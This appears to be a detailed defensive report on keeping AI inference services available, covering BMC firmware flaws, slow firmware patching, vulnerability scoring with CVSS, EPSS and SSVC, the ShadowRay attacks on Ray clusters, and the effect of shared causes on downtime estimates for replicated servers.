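CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for US federal agencies to apply the fixes or stop using any product without one.

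CISA did not describe the attackers, the victims or the effects, and GCVE lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Unknown". In Eclypsium's *BTS #54* (2025), a podcast episode from the following week, the host said the company had no evidence implicating any group. He had got the names of several Chinese groups from a language model, but that is only a guess. There is no public report that anyone used the flaw to stop an inference service.

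Older attacks on other BMCs are better documented, and some were destructive. Moore describes iLOBleed, malware found in 2021 inside the BMCs of HPE servers, which could wipe a server's disks on command. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes attackers who guessed BMC passwords, then booted the servers from their own disk image, which let them encrypt or erase the files. In July 2026, Techzine reported that researchers at Lava had found a ransom note on an HPE management interface that was open to the internet.

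### Why recovery may need someone on site

Restarting the model or reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove an intruder from the BMC. Reinstalling rewrites only the server's disk, and the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate chip. A firmware update may also fail to remove the intruder, because the BMC installs its own updates and reports its own version. The iLOBleed malware exploited this by faking upgrades while staying in place.

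The work involved depends on what the attacker changed:

- If the attacker only switched servers off and the owner can still log in to the BMC, recovery takes minutes. The operator deletes the attacker's account, turns the server on and loads the model. The route the attacker used must be closed first, or the servers will go off again.
- If the attacker changed the passwords or keeps rebooting the machine, someone probably has to go to the data centre, unplug the management cable and reset the BMC by hand.
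- If the host's startup firmware is damaged but the BMC is healthy, the operator may be able to restore the firmware remotely, since this is one of the BMC's normal jobs.
- If the BMC's own firmware is damaged, a technician may have to rewrite the chip with special equipment or replace the board.

Physical repairs take a long time when many machines need them. Suppose an attacker damages 100 servers and each repair takes 45 minutes. Two technicians would need 37.5 hours of continuous work, even with every part in stock. The CrowdStrike outage was slow to clear because many machines had to be fixed in person, even though their hardware was undamaged.

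A less serious attack disables only the BMC. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* describes a flaw that lets anyone on the network disrupt the BMC's web interface without logging in. Its severity score is only 5.3, and a running model would presumably keep serving requests. But if the server then crashed for another reason, the operator might be unable to restart it remotely.

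### How one intruder can reach many machines

Operators usually connect BMCs to a management network so that a few administrators can look after thousands of servers. Wes Dobry of Eclypsium pointed out in the podcast that a workstation able to reach one BMC can probably reach them all, and that attacking a thousand takes no more effort than attacking one. Dobry thought an attacker could switch off an entire data centre this way.

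Replicas on different servers would then fail together. A second data centre may not help, because providers often buy the same equipment for it. Eclypsium warned of this in 2023 when discussing two earlier MegaRAC flaws. Shared passwords add to the risk because, as Lava's researchers told Techzine, a stolen login often works on several management interfaces, including ones with no software flaw.

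Vlad Babkin, who found CVE-2024-54085, gave two explanations for why few attacks are known so far. Large data centres usually keep BMCs separate from their ordinary networks, and attacks may have gone unnoticed because few organisations monitor these devices.

A separate management network is also easy to set up incorrectly. Some BMCs share the server's ordinary network port, and a machine may use that port for management if the dedicated port has no cable plugged in. The BMC is then on the same network as the inference server.

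On many machines, a program with root access on the server can also command the BMC over an internal channel that requires no password. If the BMC's software has a flaw, an intruder could then reach the management network. Giving an untrusted tenant a whole machine protects other tenants from driver flaws and Rowhammer, but it also gives that tenant root access and therefore access to this channel.

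Moore reports that companies that rent out whole machines disable the channel, but mistakes can still expose the BMC. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, software that prepares physical machines for cloud users, which let someone with permission to deploy a machine send commands to its BMC. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a customer could leave altered BMC firmware on a machine for the next customer, so a provider has to check the firmware as well as erase the disks between rentals.

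### Weaknesses that persist in GPU servers

AMI and several server makers have released fixes for CVE-2024-54085, but similar weaknesses keep appearing in other BMCs, including those in AI servers.

A BMC that requires signed firmware installs an update only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer, which should stop even an administrator from loading harmful code. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw that let attackers get around this check. Researchers at the security company Binarly then bypassed the fix, and *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the fix for that flaw was also incomplete. Ivanov returned to the subject for a third time in January 2026, in *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), and said he hoped it would be the last.

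Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports that, according to Binarly's founder, the affected machines include some in AI data centres. An attacker would first need to gain administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the file. Signed firmware is still worth having because it blocks the simplest way to damage a board, but the three rounds of fixes are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

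Moore's 2026 research covered far more equipment. With the help of language models, he examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws, most of which can be exploited only after logging in. He traced how far an attacker could get on products including several Supermicro generations and NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The affected firmware listed in *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, again includes AMI's MegaRAC, along with firmware from HPE, Dell and Supermicro, and OpenBMC, an open-source alternative that NVIDIA and others build on. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login.

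Moore also scanned management devices on the public internet and inside company networks, nearly all of them BMCs in the second group.

| Devices an attacker could take over without a password | Public internet | Company networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through flaws known before Moore's work | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| With Moore's findings added | 22.9% | 29.2% |

The public figures look better partly because about a fifth of the devices were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Without the decoys, the 22.9% rises to roughly 29%, the same as inside companies. An operator's management network therefore probably contains many devices that anyone who got onto it could easily compromise. runZero sells software for finding such devices, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Moore has also published the scanning tool.

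IPMI has a further weakness that no patch can remove, because its standard requires the BMC to send a value derived from the user's password before the user has authenticated. An attacker who knows a username can collect this value and guess the password offline. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that Lava found more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet with this weakness. According to BTW Media, two were Supermicro systems at a GPU provider, and Lava recovered their factory passwords.

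### Why firmware fixes arrive late

An operator can install a vLLM fix on the day vLLM's developers release it, but a MegaRAC fix has to go through the server makers first. AMI sends it to them, and each adapts it to its own models, tests it and publishes an update. For CVE-2024-54085, Network World reports that HPE released its update on 20 March 2025 and Lenovo on 17 April. Asus's updates were dated March but seem to have appeared only in April.

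The operator must then find out which servers need the update. Makers use their own version numbers, sometimes a different series for each model, so the operator can learn little by comparing a BMC's version with AMI's. Babkin said the only precise test for this flaw was to try to exploit it. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* reports that OpenBMC presents the same difficulty because IBM, Intel and Supermicro each maintain their own variant.

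Installing the update also means taking the server out of service, which is hard to justify for a component that seems to be working. Ars Technica reports that in one earlier campaign against HP servers, the attackers used a flaw that HP had patched four years before. Some old servers will never get a fix, and new ones often arrive with outdated firmware.

### Which defences are worth the effort

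Because updates are slow, restricting access to the BMC matters more than it does for most software. Cloudflare keeps its management networks off the internet and makes each one accessible only from within its own data centre. An intruder on one network should therefore be unable to switch off servers in other data centres, where replicas could keep serving requests.

Moore recommends turning IPMI off where possible, then disabling the internal channel from the host, and giving every device its own username and password. He also suggests putting each BMC on a separate virtual network, so that a compromised one can't be used to attack the others. This last measure does the most to prevent a fleet-wide outage, but it won't stop an attacker who controls an administrator's workstation with access to every BMC. That workstation needs at least as much protection as the BMCs.

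An inventory of the firmware version on each server helps an operator find machines that missed an update. When Cloudflare checked its own fleet, it found that some of its firmware versions were vulnerable and others were not. An inventory cannot reliably find a BMC that an attacker already controls, because the BMC reports its own version number. Unexpected new accounts are a better warning sign if the logs go to another machine.

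Some boards can restore themselves from a recovery image, a spare copy of the firmware. This could allow operators to repair a board in a few minutes instead of replacing it, but only if an attacker with full control of the BMC cannot overwrite the spare copy as well. Operators should ask the manufacturer about this before buying, and test recovery on one machine before they have to use it on many.

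Spare servers shorten an outage when repairs would take days. A spare that is switched off but plugged in still has a running BMC, so an attacker on the management network could damage it along with the servers in use. Operators should keep at least some spares unplugged or on a separate management network, and update the spares' firmware before putting them into service.

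## How defenders list and rank the weaknesses

When a new flaw becomes public, operators first have to find out whether they run the affected software or hardware. A firmware inventory like Cloudflare's lets them check one layer of a server, and they need similar records for the other layers.

### Building the inventory

A **software bill of materials** (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program, with their versions. Build tools can generate one for each container image. A thorough SBOM also lists components bundled inside packages, such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg. An SBOM usually covers only what is in the container, so the operator has to record everything beneath the container separately.

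| Layer | What to record | A flaw this helps to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference server and libraries | Versions, bundled components, features in use | The video decoder flaw in vLLM |
| Kernel | The running version as well as the installed one | The AppArmor crash |
| GPU driver | The version of the loaded module, on hosts and in virtual machines | CVE-2025-23282 |
| Firmware | BMC, BIOS and microcode versions | The MegaRAC login bypass |
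| GPU | Model, memory type, ECC setting | GPUThor |
| Sharing and network | Who shares each GPU, and who can reach each service | Shared failures under MPS |

Matching software versions to flaws can be difficult. CVE-2025-23282, the driver flaw that matches IBM's attack on Azure, affects several series of drivers that NVIDIA maintains side by side. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025), the first safe versions are 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05. Version 580.82.07 therefore has the flaw, even though its number is higher than 570.195.03, which is safe. A script that compares version numbers as text might also treat 570.86.15, the version Quarkslab tested, as newer than 570.195.03, because 8 comes after 1.

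Some scanners match an inventory against the standard product names that NVD's analysts add to each record. But in CIRCL's copy of NVD's entry, this flaw still had the status "Awaiting Analysis", and CVELogic's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025) lists no affected products. A scanner that relied only on those names would miss the flaw even with a perfect inventory. NVIDIA's own bulletins and the Linux distributions' trackers are safer sources, although their urgency ratings don't always match. Red Hat and SUSE rate this flaw high, and Ubuntu rates it medium.

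Other weaknesses have no matching CVE entry. SGLang contained the same unsafe lines as vLLM, but the CVE named only vLLM. NVIDIA published its notice about GPUThor without a CVE, so an owner of RTX A6000 cards who searched by CVE would not have found it. Shared failure under MPS may never get a CVE, because NVIDIA documents it as normal behaviour. An operator can keep a second list of such weaknesses, with the hardware or setting each one depends on.

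### Scoring a crash with CVSS

Many operators sort the flaws that affect them by CVSS score. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains the standard, publishes the formula and an online calculator. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the part of the system that contains the flaw, the score is the sum of two numbers:

**Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]**

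**Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI**

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four variables describe the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires, and whether it needs another user to do something. Easier attacks get higher values. The base score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10.

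Triton's CVE-2026-47628, which lets an attacker use some resource without limit, illustrates the calculation. MITRE (2026) describes a simple network attack that needs no login and affects only availability. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum of the unrounded values is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, the score in the public record.

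The operator can then adjust the score to its own circumstances. Marking availability as highly important multiplies A by 1.5, from 0.56 to 0.84. This raises the impact to 5.39 and the score to 9.3, which NVD would class as critical.

A local crash that any ordinary user can cause has the same impact, but its exploitability is only 1.83, so it scores 5.5. Marking availability as highly important raises the score to 7.3. If remote customers can run code on the host, the operator might also change the attack vector from local to network, which raises it to 8.3. Changing the vector is a judgement call, because the standard's definition of "local" already includes people who log in remotely. It seems reasonable for a company that rents out GPUs, since anyone who opens an account becomes a local user.

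| Flaw | Base score | Availability highly important | Remote customers can also run code on the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote crash, no login | 7.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Local crash by an ordinary user | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23282 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

FIRST's calculator applies the same formula, so a reader can reproduce all nine scores by entering the ratings.

The adjustments reverse the order of the last two rows. CVE-2025-23282 is rated high on all three effects, so its total impact is already at the formula's cap and the availability setting doesn't raise its score. An operator using only base scores would fix it well before the flaw that only causes a local crash, but one that cares most about staying online has good reason to fix the crash flaw first, since it is also easier to exploit.

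### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS has only three ratings for availability, and a complete stoppage gets the highest one regardless of how many models stop or for how long. Suppose one local flaw crashes a single worker, taking one model offline for 20 seconds, and another causes a kernel panic on a machine with eight models, taking each offline for 20 minutes. Both flaws can score 5.5, although the second causes 160 minutes of total model downtime, 480 times as much as the first.

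Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System has a "scope" rating for damage that spreads beyond the part responsible for the flaw, but it can only be set to "changed" or "unchanged". Version 4 added an optional label for whether a system recovers by itself, needs a person's help or cannot recover. The label doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't help an operator who sorts by score.

The score also says nothing about whether all the replicas run the affected version, or whether a restart gives the attacker another chance.

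### Predicted attacks and known attacks

A severe flaw may never be exploited. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses features such as the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public.

CIRCL lists an EPSS score of 0.16% for CVE-2025-23282 on 20 June 2026, or about one chance in 600 of exploitation. Roughly 94% of scored flaws had a higher probability. The score had been 0.01% the previous October, according to CVELogic, so it rose sixteenfold but remained very low.

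EPSS is probably less reliable for GPU driver flaws than for flaws in web servers. The model is trained on attacks that security companies detect, mostly by monitoring network traffic, and a tenant who attacks the GPU driver from inside a rented container sends no unusual traffic. An EPSS score is also an average over attackers and victims worldwide, so a cloud company with thousands of anonymous tenants may face a much higher risk than a low score suggests.

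CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, including the MegaRAC login bypass. A flaw's presence on the list is a good reason to patch it immediately, but attackers may also be using flaws that aren't on it. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, keeps a longer list. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of them (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

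These lists also depend on victims or investigators to identify the flaws used in an attack, and NHN Cloud has not identified those used in its break-in. ThreatRoundup suggests five high-severity flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin as possibilities, but nothing public connects any of them to the break-in, so this attack is not yet grounds for listing them.

### SSVC, a decision tree for patching

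Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. The user works through a decision tree by answering questions about a flaw. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a version with five inputs: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, its technical impact, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system, and the possible harm to the public.

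The tree has four outcomes, which SecurityWeek explains relative to an organisation's normal update schedule. "Track" means patching on that schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring for changes. "Attend" means patching sooner and telling supervisors. "Act" means patching as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved.

CISA publishes its own answers to the first three questions in many CVE records and leaves the last two to each organisation. Its answers for the driver flaw and the Triton flaw are quite different.

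| | CVE-2025-23282 (driver) | CVE-2026-47628 (Triton) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known exploitation | None | None |
| Attackers can automate it | No | Yes |
| Technical impact | Total | Partial |
| Outcome if the system is of low or medium importance | Track | Track |
| Outcome if the system is of high importance | Track* | Attend |

Nearly every GPU server is highly important to a company whose business is inference, so the company should patch Triton ahead of schedule and can leave the driver until the next planned update. Waiting on the driver is sensible if the company runs only its own software, but too lax if it rents containers to strangers, because each tenant already has the access that the driver attack requires.

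The "partial" rating for Triton shows a bias in the method. SSVC reserves "total" for flaws that give an attacker full control of the software or all its data, so a flaw that stops the service completely still counts as partial. An operator can compensate if it remembers to account for the outage when answering the question about its mission. CISA assessed the driver flaw in October 2025. If exploit code has become public since then, the exploitation rating of "none" is out of date, and the outcome for an important system would rise to Attend.

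In June 2026 CISA made similar criteria binding on US federal agencies through a directive, BOD 26-04, which requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the urgency depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Garrity reports that the shortest deadline is three days. In 2025, agencies had three weeks to deal with the MegaRAC flaw.

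The last criterion again gives higher priority to flaws that lead to a takeover. A private operator that copied the directive would probably delay fixing many of the crashes that matter most to its users.

### More flaws, but not many more attacks

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the organisations that assign numbers to flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, or more than 300 a day. This was over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, which supplied the count, attributes most of the discoveries to researchers using AI. Even specialists underestimated the increase. FIRST raised its forecast by 46% in the middle of the year but still expected only about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

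Exploitation has grown much more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The additions were equal to 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Many of the 495 flaws predate 2026, so the 1.4% figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw from that year. About 30% had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack, according to the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Attackers will presumably exploit more of this year's flaws later, so an operator that defers fixing a flaw needs to review the decision from time to time.

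Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. For 23% of the flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, which was too early for any patching schedule to help.

Google's figures are somewhat more worrying than VulnCheck's. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck found that about 200 flaws became known as exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in the two previous years. The two companies use different criteria and periods, so both could be right.

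The surge makes the inventory more useful to an operator, because most of those 300 flaws a day are in software the operator doesn't run. A third of the 495 exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites. Only 28 were in AI products, but those products include Ray and Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine.

### What attackers did with Ray clusters

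Ray is open-source software that runs Python programs, including those for training and inference, across a cluster of machines. Attacks on Ray are among the best evidence of what intruders do once they control AI servers.

CVE-2023-48022 lets anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's job interface run a program on the cluster without logging in. Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability, because they intend Ray only for a "strictly-controlled network environment", and they had released no patch by November 2025. A scanner can therefore report the flaw but has no fixed version to recommend, so the operator has to check who can reach the cluster.

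In March 2024, Oligo Security revealed that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers in a campaign it called ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. In November 2025, Oligo's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Some were researchers' decoys, and Oligo doesn't say how many were vulnerable.

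The second group mainly wanted computing time to mine cryptocurrency. Its software usually took about 60% of a machine's processors to make the owner less likely to notice. On one system with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied. The attackers were less careful in one cluster of more than a thousand machines, where about 60% of the machines ran at full processor load.

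| What the attackers did | Likely reason | Effect on availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Money | Slower work for the cluster's owner |
| Killed other programs that used a lot of processor time | More capacity for mining | A possible outage, as a side effect |
| Took database passwords | Resale or further break-ins | None directly |
| Flooded outside websites with connections | Perhaps to harm rival miners | A deliberate outage, but for someone else |

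The second row matters most here because the attackers' scripts, which looked for competing miners, also killed any other program that used more than a quarter of the processor. A busy inference server could easily use that much. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the groups competing for these machines often ended legitimate work, though they don't say whether any of it involved a model serving users.

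The intruders could take models offline but had little reason to do it on purpose, because a cryptocurrency miner earns money only while the machine keeps running. VulnCheck saw similar behavior with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Attackers who broke into VulnCheck's decoys collected passwords, installed miners and tried to reach other machines.

This is only weak evidence that deliberate outages are rare. Mining campaigns attack every server they can find, including decoys, so researchers notice them. An attacker trying to take a particular company offline would have no reason to attack a decoy with no users, and the victim might mistake the crash for a hardware fault. Extortion would also make outages profitable, as it did for the attackers who encrypted HPE servers.

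### Where threat models put these flaws

A threat model sets out what could go wrong, who could cause it and how. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft wrote with Harvard researchers in 2019, lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of accidental failure. Most of the attacks target the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or altering an image so that the model misclassifies it. The last is exploiting software dependencies, in which the attacker uses an ordinary bug, such as a buffer overflow, rather than attacking the algorithm. This category also covers crashes, but a reader looking for outages could overlook it because Microsoft's example is a corrupt input that causes a wrong classification.

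MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Its denial-of-service entry mostly covers floods of requests and inputs that need excessive computation, and another entry covers supply chain compromises, including those of software and hardware. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computers in general. It has entries for crashing a system through a software flaw and for hijacking computing resources, and it lists ShadowRay as a campaign. Operators need both catalogues, because ATLAS alone would give them little help with a frozen driver or a BMC that someone has switched off.

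Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is similarly divided. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists "availability breakdown" among attackers' possible aims, but the methods it describes are mainly poisoned data and inputs that slow the model down. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework starts with identifying what an organization owns and depends on, so it fits the flaws in this stack better than the taxonomy does.

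### Is this ordinary IT security?

The case for treating these flaws as ordinary IT security problems is strong. Public records classify them under the same labels as flaws in other software. Triton's unlimited allocation and the driver's double free, for example, belong to categories many years older than language models. Familiar remedies such as patching, restricting network access and separating tenants would have prevented most of the outages and break-ins described so far. Ray's maintainers take this view when they tell operators to enforce security outside the cluster, with firewalls and similar controls.

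If a company gives "AI security" to a separate team, that team may study prompts and training data while nobody looks after the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Xiao and colleagues complained in 2017 that discussions of deep learning security concentrated on the models and neglected the code that runs them.

Defenders who favor methods specific to machine learning can cite GRIEF, which found failures in vLLM and SGLang that ordinary fuzzers, rate limits and health checks would probably miss. Its designers knew how those servers fill their caches, so they could look for these failures.

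Lumelsky and Elbaz make the related argument that code scanners cannot detect attacks on Ray because Ray is meant to run the programs users submit, so defenders have to monitor what those programs do. They work for a company that sells such monitoring. Their point is correct, but it applies to any system that runs jobs for its users, with or without AI.

The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. The existing methods work for flaws that are already public, provided that the inventory includes GPUs and drivers and someone adjusts the scores for availability. Finding new flaws in the scheduler or the cache, or recognising them in use, takes people who understand inference. If a security team without that knowledge had received a report of one of the wrong answers that GRIEF produced, the team would probably have closed it as a mistake by the model.

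## How defenders estimate downtime

To estimate expected hours of downtime, an operator can start from records of accidental failures, calculate how much its replicas reduce downtime, and then treat attacks separately. A CVSS or EPSS score does not give this estimate directly.

### Accidental failures on the Delta supercomputer

One of the most detailed public records comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 11.7 million GPU hours on Delta's 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. The data run to March 2025 and span 895 days for the A100s and 146 for the H100s. The team searched the system logs for serious GPU errors, counting rapid repeats of the same error only once. It then used the job scheduler's records to find which jobs failed and how long each node (a server with four or eight GPUs) was out of service.

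| | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time between serious errors, per node | 154 hours | 292 hours |
| Mean repair time | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Availability per node | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Mean time between uncorrectable memory errors, per GPU | 283,271 hours | 88,768 hours |
| Errors in the GPU System Processor (GSP) | 3,857 | 3 |

Each node was therefore down for 9 to 10 minutes a day. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,168 GPUs, including A40s, and estimated availability at 99.5%, or about 7 minutes of downtime a day. It recorded more frequent errors but estimated that repairs took only 0.3 hours on average.

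The GSP was the A100's weak point. More than 99% of its errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable until staff reset it or rebooted the node, which took 23 hours in one case. Delta's engineers noticed that the errors often occurred during heavy machine learning benchmarks. The H100s had almost no GSP errors, though the team watched them for only a sixth as long. The H100s' weak point was memory, partly because each has 96 GB, compared with 40 GB on each A100.

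The availability figures are rough because the team assumed that every serious error takes a node out of service. About 95% of the H100 errors came from the memory management unit, and a faulty user program can cause those without harming the GPU. Under the team's assumption, the nodes would have lost about 17,000 hours in total, but the paper reports only 5,700, which would put availability at about 99.8%. The earlier version of the paper gives the same 5,700 hours for a different period, so that total may be out of date.

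However, the figures cover only GPU errors. The earlier version also lists eight outages of the whole system. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one. GPU errors caused none of them, so counting GPU errors would not have helped predict them.

Cui and colleagues also estimated how much spare capacity such failures require by simulating a month-long training job that needs all 608 H100s. To keep running 99.9% of the time, the job would need 5% more GPUs, or 31, if each recovery takes 2.2 hours, and 2% more if each takes five minutes. The earlier version estimated 5–20% under different assumptions about failure rates and repair times. An inference service with many separate replicas probably needs less spare capacity, since one failed GPU stops only the replica that uses it.

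### Failure rates in inference clusters

Newer data from inference clusters look quite different. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 weeks of failures in a cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas. Dynamo is NVIDIA's open-source software for running inference servers across many machines. The cluster had 5,762 restarts, or roughly one every 79 hours for each replica, and the median recovery took 3.5 minutes.

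Recovery took 2,967 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of the cluster's total, which suggests availability of around 99.9%. True availability is somewhat lower because the count excludes the time between a failure and its detection. The replicas failed more often than Delta's nodes but recovered much faster.

Hardware seems to have caused few of these restarts. In at least 4,443 of them, or 77%, the GPUs appeared healthy and only the software had to restart. The team recorded three episodes that required a GPU reset, though it couldn't classify the other 1,319 restarts. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much cheaper cluster, which served language models for a year on 128 second-hand V100 GPUs. Only eight of its 58 incidents required new hardware: five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

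Training clusters may be a poor guide to inference. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, in which hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. GPU memory was the most common cause. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, so each server interrupted it about once every 435 days on average.

These rates also differ because the teams counted different things. The Delta study counted errors in a log, NVIDIA's team counted restarts, and Meta counted interruptions to one job. Studies at Microsoft also disagreed about causes. Ranganathan and colleagues attributed most incidents to the inference engine, while *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) named infrastructure as the main cause. An operator should use published rates only until it has a few months of its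 own records.

### What two replicas are worth

AWS's rule for components that a service cannot do without, written as a formula, is

**A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ**

A node that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 44 hours a year. If a large model is spread across two such nodes and needs both, its availability is 0.995 × 0.995, or 99.0%, and it is down for 87 hours a year.

Now suppose each node runs a complete replica and either one can serve all the users. The service fails only when both are down:

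**A = 1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)**

Each of the two nodes is down 0.5% of the time, so both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time. Availability is 99.9975%, which means 13 minutes of downtime a year.

That result depends on two assumptions. One is that a single replica can carry the full load. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues tested a case where it can't, sending two replicas requests at a rate they could handle together but not alone. They stopped one replica, which took 148 seconds to restart. The other replica's KV cache filled up after about 110 seconds, and the median wait for a first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20. By the formula, the service had no downtime, but many users would have considered it down.

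The other assumption, that the nodes fail independently, matters far more. Suppose 10% of each node's 0.5% downtime has a cause that stops both nodes, such as a network fault or a bad update. Both are then down from shared causes 0.05% of the time. Each node is down for unrelated reasons another 0.45% of the time, and these outages overlap by chance about 0.002% of the time (0.0045 × 0.0045). The total is 0.052%, so availability is 99.948%, and the service is down for 4.6 hours a year instead of 13 minutes.

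| Share of each node's downtime with a common cause | Downtime of the two-replica service in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

Shared causes account for nearly all of the 4.6 hours. A third identical replica would reduce downtime by only about 11 minutes a year, whereas halving the shared causes would reduce it by more than two hours.

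### Adding an attacker

Suppose a customer finds a request that crashes both replicas, directly or through retries, and sends it again one minute after each four-minute restart. The service then works for one minute in every five:

**1 / (1 + 4) = 20%**

Any answer that takes longer than a minute to generate never finishes. More replicas running the same software would not help.

This is the same formula that gave 22.7% downtime for GPUThor. In both cases the attacker decides how long the service runs before it fails, so accident rates cannot predict attacks. On Delta, an H100 averaged about ten years between uncorrectable memory errors, while Lin and colleagues caused one about every hour on an A6000. Nobody has shown that their method works on an H100, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Still, nobody could have predicted an hourly rate from logs of past errors on the A6000.

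An attacker can also wait until the operator has taken one replica out of service for an update, or until the busiest hour of the day. Accidents rarely stop one replica while the other is already down, which is why the two-replica formula predicts so little downtime.

No public data would let an operator estimate how many such attacks to expect in a year, but the operator can calculate how much downtime one would cause. If the attack keeps the service offline 80% of the time until the sender is blocked, and the operator needs six hours to find and block the sender, the service loses 4.8 hours. Accidents cause less downtime than that in a whole year in the example. If the operator needs only 30 minutes, the service loses 24 minutes. Blocking an attacker is therefore worth practising and timing, though the usual availability formula doesn't include the time it takes.

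### Measuring the inputs

The share of downtime with a common cause is the hardest input to measure. Past outages help, but they are rare, and a year without a shared failure doesn't mean the share is zero. Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 96% of Microsoft's serious incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model. Incidents therefore seldom spread from one service to another, but the replicas behind a single endpoint may still have failed together.

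An operator can supplement the records by listing what its replicas share. For two replicas, the list might look like this:

| Component | Replica A | Replica B | Could one flaw stop both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference server | vLLM 0.25.0 | vLLM 0.25.0 | Yes, with a single request |
| GPU driver | 580 series | 570 series | Probably, since the two series share much of their code |
| Machine | Server 1 | Server 2 | No, for a kernel panic or a failed GPU |
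| Management network | Same | Same | Yes, through the BMCs |
| Storage for the weights | Same | Same | Only if they have to restart |

In the last row, both replicas keep running when the storage fails, so the operator discovers the dependency only when a crashed replica cannot reload its model.

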